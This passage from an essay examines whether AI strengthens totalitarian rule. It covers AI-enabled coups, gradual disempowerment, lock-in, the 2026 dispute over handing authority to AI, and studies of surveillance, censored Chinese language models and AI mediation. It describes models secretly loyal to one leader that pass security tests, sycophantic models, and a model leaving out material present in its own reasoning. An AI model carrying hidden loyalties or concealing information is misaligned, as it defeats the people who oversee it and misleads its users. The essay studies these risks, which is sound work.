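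Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI also tried six models on tasks from its own daily work, and none met its standard for an employee. These limits may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

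Mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check whether a proof is correct. No existing program can do the same for an agricultural policy. A state that has silenced its agronomists and relies on AI for new farming methods would need some other way to tell real discoveries from false claims, which the Soviet state lacked in Lysenko's time. It could run honest trials on a few farms, but someone would have to be free to report that they failed.

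Censorship causes a similar problem. If the rulers train a model to avoid certain subjects, it will produce no discoveries in them. But they could keep an uncensored model for themselves, much as a Soviet design bureau kept Wiener's withdrawn book on cybernetics. They might need to trust only a few dozen people with it, whereas letting physicists think freely meant trusting thousands.

None of this shows that a totalitarian state could have created AI. The models learned from centuries of work by mathematicians who argued with one another, and American companies built the ones that proved these results. But a closed state could buy, copy or steal them. Turchin's forecast of decay depends on his premise that only people can create, which no longer holds in at least one demanding field. His other objection to totalitarianism, that it takes away people's human essence, doesn't depend on that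 premise.

### Soldiers who might refuse

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners, including the head of the KGB and the minister of defence, detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They controlled nearly all of the country's military and security forces, but they could use them only if the people in those forces were willing to act. They wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin and thousands of supporters had gathered. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

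Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that AI could remove this obstacle. A small group can't seize a country unless many others help or at least stand aside. When AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader who controls those systems no longer has to persuade anyone.

They describe several ways this could happen. A president or general could replace personnel with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Armies might adopt AI systems to keep up with rival countries, without settling whom the systems should obey in a constitutional crisis. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him. Military robots with this hidden loyalty might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. AI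 systems increasingly help to build their successors, so they could also pass the loyalty on. A few leaders could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, break into computers, persuade people and design weapons until nobody could stop these leaders.

Some arithmetic shows why replacing people matters. Suppose that a coup needs 100 officers, and that each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, which would stop it. If they decide independently, the probability that the coup goes ahead is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. With only ten officers, it is about 60 percent. If 100 copies of one AI model replace the officers, they are likely to respond to the same order in the same way, so the probability is about 95 percent, as it would be with a single officer. The human figures are rough because real officers watch one another and don't decide independently. The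 copies' similarity could also provide a defence, because if the developers train the model to refuse, all 100 copies refuse.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want AI companies to write and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, to search models for hidden loyalties, and to share their best systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single developer's loyalties can decide the outcome.

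Having to trust the machines is a difficulty for the plotters. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that somebody who seizes power through AI can't easily also use people to keep the AI under control, which makes it easier for a system with other aims to take power. This might deter a careful plotter, but if a coup went ahead, everyone else would lose their freedom whether the plotter or the AI ended up in power.

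One practical objection is that armies still consist mainly of people and will not replace all their soldiers at once. Another is that other countries, and the plotters' opponents at home, would have AI systems too. These are good reasons to think the danger depends on how unevenly AI spreads. Both safeguards are weaker in a country whose government is the only large buyer of military AI.

Turchin thought totalitarianism was strong because it gave people the feeling of belonging to an enormous whole. But a ruler with obedient machines doesn't need to give his subjects that feeling or convert them to an ideology. He could leave them outside the system, where they would resemble the "human plankton" of the 1989 manifesto more than the totalitarian person.

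### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone setting out to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them in line partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
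3. As AI takes over the work, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. Companies can turn money into political influence, for example, and political influence into more money.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence events, and they may even be unable to feed themselves.

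Kulveit and colleagues observe that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus, which limits how much it can harm the population it recruits from. AI would weaken this limit, make surveillance more thorough, and make protests easier to predict and prevent. If AI systems produced most of a country's income, the government would depend less on taxing its citizens and have less reason to educate them or give them a vote. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret might become too complicated for anyone to follow without a machine.

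Their evidence on taxes comes from rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and tend to take less notice of their citizens. The Soviet Union became a partial example during the oil boom of the 1970s. But Norway has earned a great deal from oil since that decade and remained a democracy. Institutions that exist before the money arrives can evidently survive it, so much depends on what kind of state a country has when AI begins to produce most of its income.

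Kulveit and colleagues probably exaggerate how well this dependence protected people in the past. They write that historical systems which failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. The Soviet state depended on Ukrainian peasants for grain, yet it lasted almost sixty years after the famine there. Replacing human labour would therefore take less influence from the subjects of a totalitarian state, who had little to begin with, than from the citizens of a democracy.

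Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind treat technology as the main actor and society as sliding towards catastrophe without resisting. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, regulation and conflict between groups. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps well before it does it, so trends may branch or reverse.

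This is a fair criticism of the route, but Kulveit and colleagues partly answer it. They argue that people who try to correct one system by strengthening another may end up more dependent on the second. For instance, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens no longer depend on the companies, but they depend entirely on the government. Timing also matters. A strike works because someone needs the strikers. If AI gradually removes that need, resistance is much more likely to succeed early than late, and people who wait until they have clearly lost influence may have nothing left to withhold.

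### Better information or better flattery

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could reverse the outcome of the Cold War's contest between economic systems. Twentieth-century dictatorships were at a disadvantage because they gathered information in one place and could not process it. Machine learning improves with more data, so gathering it in one place might become an advantage. Glushkov had hoped for something like this from his computer network. In terms of Ashby's law, AI would also give the centre more responses, so it would no longer have to send the same fifty orders to a thousand different districts.

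In the best-known reply, *Spirals of Delusion*, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace (2022) agree that machine learning looks ideal for an autocrat, because it seems to offer a way to learn what his subjects think without elections or open debate. But they argue that it will tend to reinforce the regime's own ideology and fantasies, because the data already contain the rulers' biases and the people at the top are badly placed to notice. Democracies have biased data too, but their newspapers and opposition parties can point out the bias.

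An error can reinforce itself. Suppose that two cities are equally discontented, and that the police have 100 cameras, each of which catches one dissident a year. They happen to start with 60 cameras in city A and 40 in city B, so they record 60 dissidents in A and 40 in B. Each year, a program divides the next year's cameras in proportion to the squares of these numbers, because its designers want to concentrate on trouble spots. City A gets 69 cameras in the second year, 84 in the third and 96 in the fourth. Each year's figures seem to confirm that A is the disloyal city, although the two remain equally discontented.

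Putting 50 cameras in each city for a year would be a cheap way for the police to discover the mistake. A ruler who relies on AI can therefore avoid delusion, as long as he is willing to test his beliefs and somebody dares to suggest it. Farrell and colleagues were also writing before language models became capable of much reasoning. A ruler today could learn from a good model that frightened people don't tell the truth in surveys.

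Whether it would do so depends on how its owners trained it. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and that models trained on such preferences learn to flatter. A dictator's officials have stronger reasons than most people to train a model that way. The old problem of subordinates hiding bad news could therefore return among the people who build and adjust the model.

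A ruler also needs less information to stay in power than to govern well. In the laboratory described by Kuran's model, the boldest of ten researchers refuses to sign a denunciation, and the other nine then refuse too. A director who could identify her from her private messages and transfer her beforehand would get nine signatures without understanding any of the laboratory's research. AI might thus leave a government badly mistaken about its economy but well informed about its opponents, and such a government could last a long time and do a lot of damage.

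### Rule without an end

Turchin wanted guarantees that no control structure would ever be final. Several writers have since asked how a final one might come about, and they call the result lock-in.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession had been the weak point of totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao Zedong kept control until they died, but their less fanatical successors loosened their systems. Caplan also thought free neighbours mattered, because they showed people living under totalitarianism that there was an alternative. He worried about longer lives for dictators, technologies that could screen or alter people's personalities, and above all a world government, which would have no neighbours. He guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least another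 thousand.

Caplan's explanation competes with Turchin's. If succession is what weakened these regimes, loss of creativity was not the decisive problem, and a regime that solved succession might last indefinitely without new ideas.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, would solve it. An institution run by such AI would not age or die. It could store a detailed description of its founders' aims and consult preserved copies of the original AI systems whenever a question of interpretation arose. They thought that such an institution, if it had overwhelming military and economic power, could pursue those aims for millions of years and possibly trillions.

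Their argument relies on the fact that digital information need not deteriorate. Suppose that an institution keeps three copies of a record, compares them every day, and corrects any bit that differs from the other two. If each copy of a bit has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping on a given day, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. For a record of a trillion bits that is three million errors a day, which is hopeless. With 17 copies, nine would have to flip together, and the chance of that is about

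24,310 × 0.001⁹ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻²³.

The chance of even one wrong bit in the whole record over a million years of daily checks is then less than 1 percent. This assumes that copies fail independently, so a war that destroyed every site at once, or a flaw in the program that compares the copies, would make the calculation invalid.

Preserving a text is easier than ensuring that it is obeyed. The institution would need AI systems that actually pursued the founders' aims, which researchers don't yet know how to ensure, and it would have to prevent any rival from growing strong enough to overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge these conditions, and claim that lock-in would become possible, not that it is likely.

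More recent writers have widened the idea of lock-in. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), added that powerful people might live indefinitely or design their successors to share their values, so that decisions made this century could last. Jedlička uses the term more loosely, as one of several interacting social mechanisms. In his account, people who object may mobilize, and a path that looks fixed can still change. The two views are compatible if lock-in begins in Jedlička's sense, as arrangements that people find inconvenient to undo, and later becomes harder to reverse.

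In this light, Turchin's fear of an absolutely stable society looks better founded than his forecast that totalitarianism must decay. The premise that whatever doesn't develop will perish makes most sense when there are rivals that do develop, and a world state would have none. If it had creative machines, it might keep producing new technology forever while its political order stayed the same, a combination Turchin didn't consider.

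AI could also be used to carry out Turchin's own wish to perpetuate the need for development. Machines could enforce that need on later generations, but this would break his rule. He could avoid the contradiction only by having the machines protect people's ability to change the system, including the machines' part in it.

### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026, the people building AI systems were arguing publicly about how much authority to give them. On 25 November, Madison Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. People who hold this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that if machines can be shown to drive more safely, it makes sense for people to drive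 less.

Mills collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei had said of safety-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That month he also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they judge worth rewarding in people. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

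Leaders of rival companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed one.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his view that no gain in efficiency or security is worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that even if a central authority could decide faster, that would not justify giving up self-government. He accused unnamed rivals of adopting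 slogans about human control while building much the same products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks.

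Amodei's remark about legitimacy gives a better reason to reject efficient despotism than Turchin's main argument does, because it would still apply if the despotism worked. Turchin's claim that totalitarianism is bound to decay gives people a reason to oppose it only if they expect it to fail.

Amodei's defence rested mainly on a distinction between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Turchin drew a similar line when he gave machines the routine work and kept the choice of goals for people. The line is clear enough for a single task but becomes less clear as tasks accumulate, since a government consists largely of people doing tasks. If AI systems assess the taxes, draft the laws and command the drones, a parliament may still choose the goals but have no independent way to tell whether anyone is pursuing them. Amodei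 made an exception for the task of developing new AI, which he wanted people to supervise closely because it could otherwise advance faster than they could control it.

Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Voters could then keep the legal right to take decisions back from the machines but no longer understand enough to use it. Turchin's rule requires that people be able to replace the highest level of control, so some of them would have to keep learning to do work that machines already do better.

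## Studies of AI in surveillance, public debate and creative work

Arguments about what rulers could do with AI are mostly forecasts, but researchers have measured some smaller effects. In China, police purchases of facial recognition reduced unrest and helped the suppliers develop more software, which fits poorly with the view that repression stifles invention. Where people chose to use AI, the results are mixed. It made short stories better but more alike. It also helped people in Britain agree on joint statements that kept the minority's views, though the developers had set the rules.

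### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), four economists, including Beraja and Kao, studied whether AI and autocracy strengthen each other. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. They then tracked each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, quarter by quarter.

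Unrest led the police to buy more facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, security agencies there bought 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology in the next quarter. Prefectures with more unrest might have bought more anyway, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the unrest that weather could predict. A thunderstorm may keep people at home while others protest elsewhere, and it has no obvious connection with a police budget. This estimate was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38.

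It is harder to tell whether protest then fell, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. The economists therefore looked at how prefectures reacted to weather that favours unrest. Where the police had an average stock of facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the increase was 0.69, a quarter less. Larger stocks of facial recognition and cameras together cut the weather's effect by more than half. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, so having a generally modern local government does not explain these reductions well.

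This does not show that protest fell across the country. In average weather, a larger stock of the technology made almost no difference to unrest, and the main result narrowly misses statistical significance in two of the four versions of the analysis. Police forces also chose where to install the technology, and those that bought more may have improved in other ways. But these forces hired fewer officers in the year after buying it, which fits the argument that AI reduces a ruler's need for people.

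The suppliers also gained. A company that received its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers. These companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another kind of government agency in a place with similar unrest.

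In this case, repression funded invention rather than excluding it. Security agencies gave the companies money and access to an enormous amount of data. One police contract, signed in Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. A company can reuse methods it improved on police data in software for shops, and the police can buy improved surveillance software after the next protest.

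Some of the gain may come from having a large customer of any kind. When Beraja and colleagues compared security contracts with other government contracts in places with unrest, and controlled for the size of the company and the contract, the advantage of security contracts shrank from about ten products to four. In one version of the analysis, it was no longer clearly different from zero. They also describe most of these products as small inventions rather than breakthroughs, and Turchin might have denied that they were creative at all. Better cameras would still be useful to a ruler, even if they didn't meet Turchin's definition of creativity.

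Since the data cover only facial-recognition companies, they can't show whether the same engineers would have invented more in another field. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) had proposed that China's prospects in AI depended on a trade-off between the harm censorship does to research and the advantage of more surveillance data. The economists measured that advantage. The censorship is easier to observe in language models, because people can ask them about anything.

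### What Chinese language models refuse

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity or social stability. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

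Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally a hundred times each. They took the topics from censored social media posts, human rights reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the American ones less than 3 percent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

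The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply less capable. Among the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least often and was the only one tested in a version released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu call this suggestive but don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals, since the models differ in many other ways. Most of the models they tested also date from 2023.

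Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a more careful design. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, each in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused when asked in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
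|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but when the request named Chinese cities, it refused and recommended official channels.

The Chinese models also refused to help people organize more often than they refused to help them state an opinion. They turned down 42 percent of requests to criticize a government, but 54 percent of requests to mobilize people in its support. This looks like an attempt to keep people from joining together on their own, whatever their purpose, which does not fit Turchin's picture of a state that draws everyone into one enthusiastic whole. Such an attempt would make sense for a ruler who has Kuran's model in mind, because people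 who can organize a rally for the government also learn how many others will turn up.

However, the government may not have wanted restrictions this broad. Companies may refuse more than the rules require, because they risk punishment for allowing too much but little for being too strict. Liu and colleagues point out that this deprives the state of information, since tolerated criticism can reveal corruption and failed policies. Chinese law also can't explain everything, because the American models were more cautious about China too. The researchers found no statistically clear difference between the two countries' models in how much they singled out political requests over other sensitive ones.

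Counting refusals can understate the censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models evaded the request without openly refusing in 23 percent of their political answers, compared with 2 percent in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, also found few outright refusals, but on sensitive subjects the model's answers left out or reframed material that appeared in its written reasoning.

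Turchin's portrait of the totalitarian person combined people who no longer have forbidden thoughts with people who have them but keep quiet. Censorship of language models has the same two forms. A developer can train a model to withhold what it could otherwise say, as the DeepSeek audit suggests. A government that controls what people publish can also keep material out of the model's training data, which is harder to undo.

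State control of the media also affects models that the government doesn't regulate. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), by Hannah Waight and colleagues, reports that when people ask about a government in its country's language, models answer more favourably if the country has little press freedom. The comparison covered 37 countries, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026). This finding is only a correlation, but a more detailed study of China supports it by tracing state-scripted news into a widely used training dataset.

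In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models from all three places refused to answer or left out information, mostly in ways that suited their provider's home audience.

None of these researchers measured whether censorship makes a model worse at chemistry or engineering. The smaller gap on less sensitive questions suggests that developers can keep the damage fairly narrow, which would suit a ruler who wants obedient citizens and inventive engineers. They don't always succeed. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby rock inscription praises Mao.

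### Whether people become alike by choice

Turchin blamed the totalitarian state for erasing differences between people, but he also complained that people in modern countries generally felt like standardized parts. An experiment with writers suggests that differences can shrink without force. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone. The others could request either one story idea or up to five from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, and 88 percent of them did. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

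Writers who could request five ideas from an AI got scores 8 percent higher for novelty and 9 percent higher for usefulness, which meant roughly how publishable the story was. The least creative writers, as measured by a word test, improved most. But the stories in both AI groups were more alike than the stories people wrote alone. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.9 points with one idea and 0.7 with five. These increases are small on the full scale, but the scores of stories by unaided writers covered a range of only about eight points.

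Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by taking the idea, but readers as a whole lose variety. A writer can't see this loss in her own story, which has improved. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, describes a similar choice for companies, which can use AI to raise the average quality of routine creative work but may make everyone's ideas more alike.

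The experiment covered only very short stories by people who were not professional writers, and they could ask the model for an idea but not discuss it. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind*, another review, concludes that AI's effect on creativity depends on the task and on how people use the tool. Someone who asks for twenty ideas and rejects them all may write a more unusual story than she would have alone.

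Switching to another company's model might not help if the models are alike, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, reported that they are. In its best-known example, the researchers asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, in which time was a river or a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found it weaker than it had looked. They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor for time and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. The weaver appeared in 13.6 percent, less often than the sculptor or the pickpocket. Some answers contained several metaphors. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

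Schaeffer and colleagues had a more basic objection to how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. The original study compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at answers to the same question that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs passed the threshold for being alike, so a good part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. This doesn't explain all of it, because pairs in the original data passed two to three times as often.

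Neither team asked a comparable group of people for metaphors. Poets have compared time to a river since antiquity, and many people would presumably do the same. Still, if 80.5 percent of the AI answers mention a river, two people who each take one at random will both get a river about 65 percent of the time (0.805² = 0.648). Knowing whether AI is narrowing people's imagination would require the same figure for people who answer without it.

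So freely chosen tools can produce some of the uniformity that Turchin blamed on force, although the measured amount is modest. People can avoid this uniformity more easily than a citizen can get around a ban on a subject. Writers can refuse the idea, and Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers by changing their instructions to the model. But people have to notice the sameness before they do anything about it, whereas censorship makes at least some people angry.

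### An AI mediator and its minorities

Turchin wanted people to join together without giving up their differences. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried something like this on a small scale with the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public argument. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published the experiment in 2024. It involved 5,734 residents of the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026).

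*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for AI mediation in small groups. Each member wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined these predictions into an overall ranking. The members then ranked the top drafts themselves, criticized the winner, and ranked a new set based on their criticisms. The process took about fifteen minutes per question.

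*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, since an even split would be 50 percent, but the AI took seconds rather than the minutes people needed. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and results were similar in a sample chosen to represent the British population.

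The first versions of the statements gave majority and minority opinions weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised versions gave the minority more than its share. The criticisms seem to have been important for this, because the voting rule alone gives a minority little protection. Suppose three members rank statement A first, C second and B last, while two rank B first, C second and A last. The kind of ranked voting the researchers used chooses A, which a majority prefers to each of the others, although the minority ranks it last. A rule based only on the least satisfied member's ranking would choose C, which nobody ranks last. Bakker and colleagues had tried such a rule in an earlier system.

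A statement can mention a minority view while the people who held it drift away from it. On some questions, groups across the experiment shifted in the same direction. They may have heard good arguments or settled for a well-written compromise, and we can't tell which from a measure of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes the philosopher Volpe's criticism that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with real deliberation. Goguen had much the same worry about Principia Cybernetica's search for agreement.

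An earlier trial suggests that people can get along better without agreeing more. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in an online political argument an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person then rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents speak. Their opinions on policy did not change. This is closer than consensus to what Turchin said he wanted, because the people became better connected without becoming more alike.

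### Who controls the mediator

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiment could reject a draft but couldn't replace the mediator. The researchers chose the questions, trained both models, picked the voting rule and stopped after one round of criticism. That is normal in an experiment, and they published their questions and data. But if a government used such a system to settle real disputes, whoever chose between A and C in the example above would have considerable power, and few citizens would know about the choice.

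Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that opaque and unpredictable models can undermine the legitimacy of the result. They suggest building fairness principles into the design and using tools to monitor whether the mediator follows them. This would help, but people would also need a way to change the principles under Turchin's rule that no level of control may be final.

AI companies have started to consult the public about their systems. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for people to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and found that the projects shared mostly unspoken assumptions. They recommend other kinds of participation, perhaps from outside the industry. A company that pays for a consultation can choose its subject and decide whether to follow the result, much as Soviet officials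 could with the local soviets. Unlike Soviet critics, however, OpenAI's critics can point this out without losing their jobs.

Taiwan used an older program, Pol.is, to consult the public about Uber in 2015. Participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software shows where groups agree and disagree. It doesn't need to write a common opinion for them, so a minority can appear as a separate group. But a vote doesn't show the reason behind it, so a participant who agrees with a statement for an unusual reason looks the same as everyone else who agrees.

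Scale is another difficulty. The mediator may be able to process thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. In Turchin's delegate hierarchy, most people would also hand over their political work, but to a friend they knew well and could recall. An AI representative might report back more reliably than a busy friend, but it would also spare its user from listening to opponents, the part of deliberation most likely to change anyone's mind.

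*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, particularly if they already distrusted AI. Leaving out those who decline would make agreement easier to reach but less representative. Offering them a human mediator would cost more, but it would let them take part without using AI.

### Which findings concern force and which concern choice

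The facial-recognition study concerns coercive integration, because the police watched people without asking them. The evidence on Chinese language models does too, to the extent that the law makes companies restrict the models. The experiments with writers, the mediator and the chat assistant concern free integration, because participants could decline the help or criticize it. The tests of metaphors involved no users, so they matter for free integration only if many people rely on such models and accept the first answer they get.

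Censored models can also cross from one category to the other. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its answers. A company in Berlin might freely choose one of these models because it is cheap and works well. Its customers would then get answers shaped by Chinese law, which they had no part in choosing, and they might never notice.
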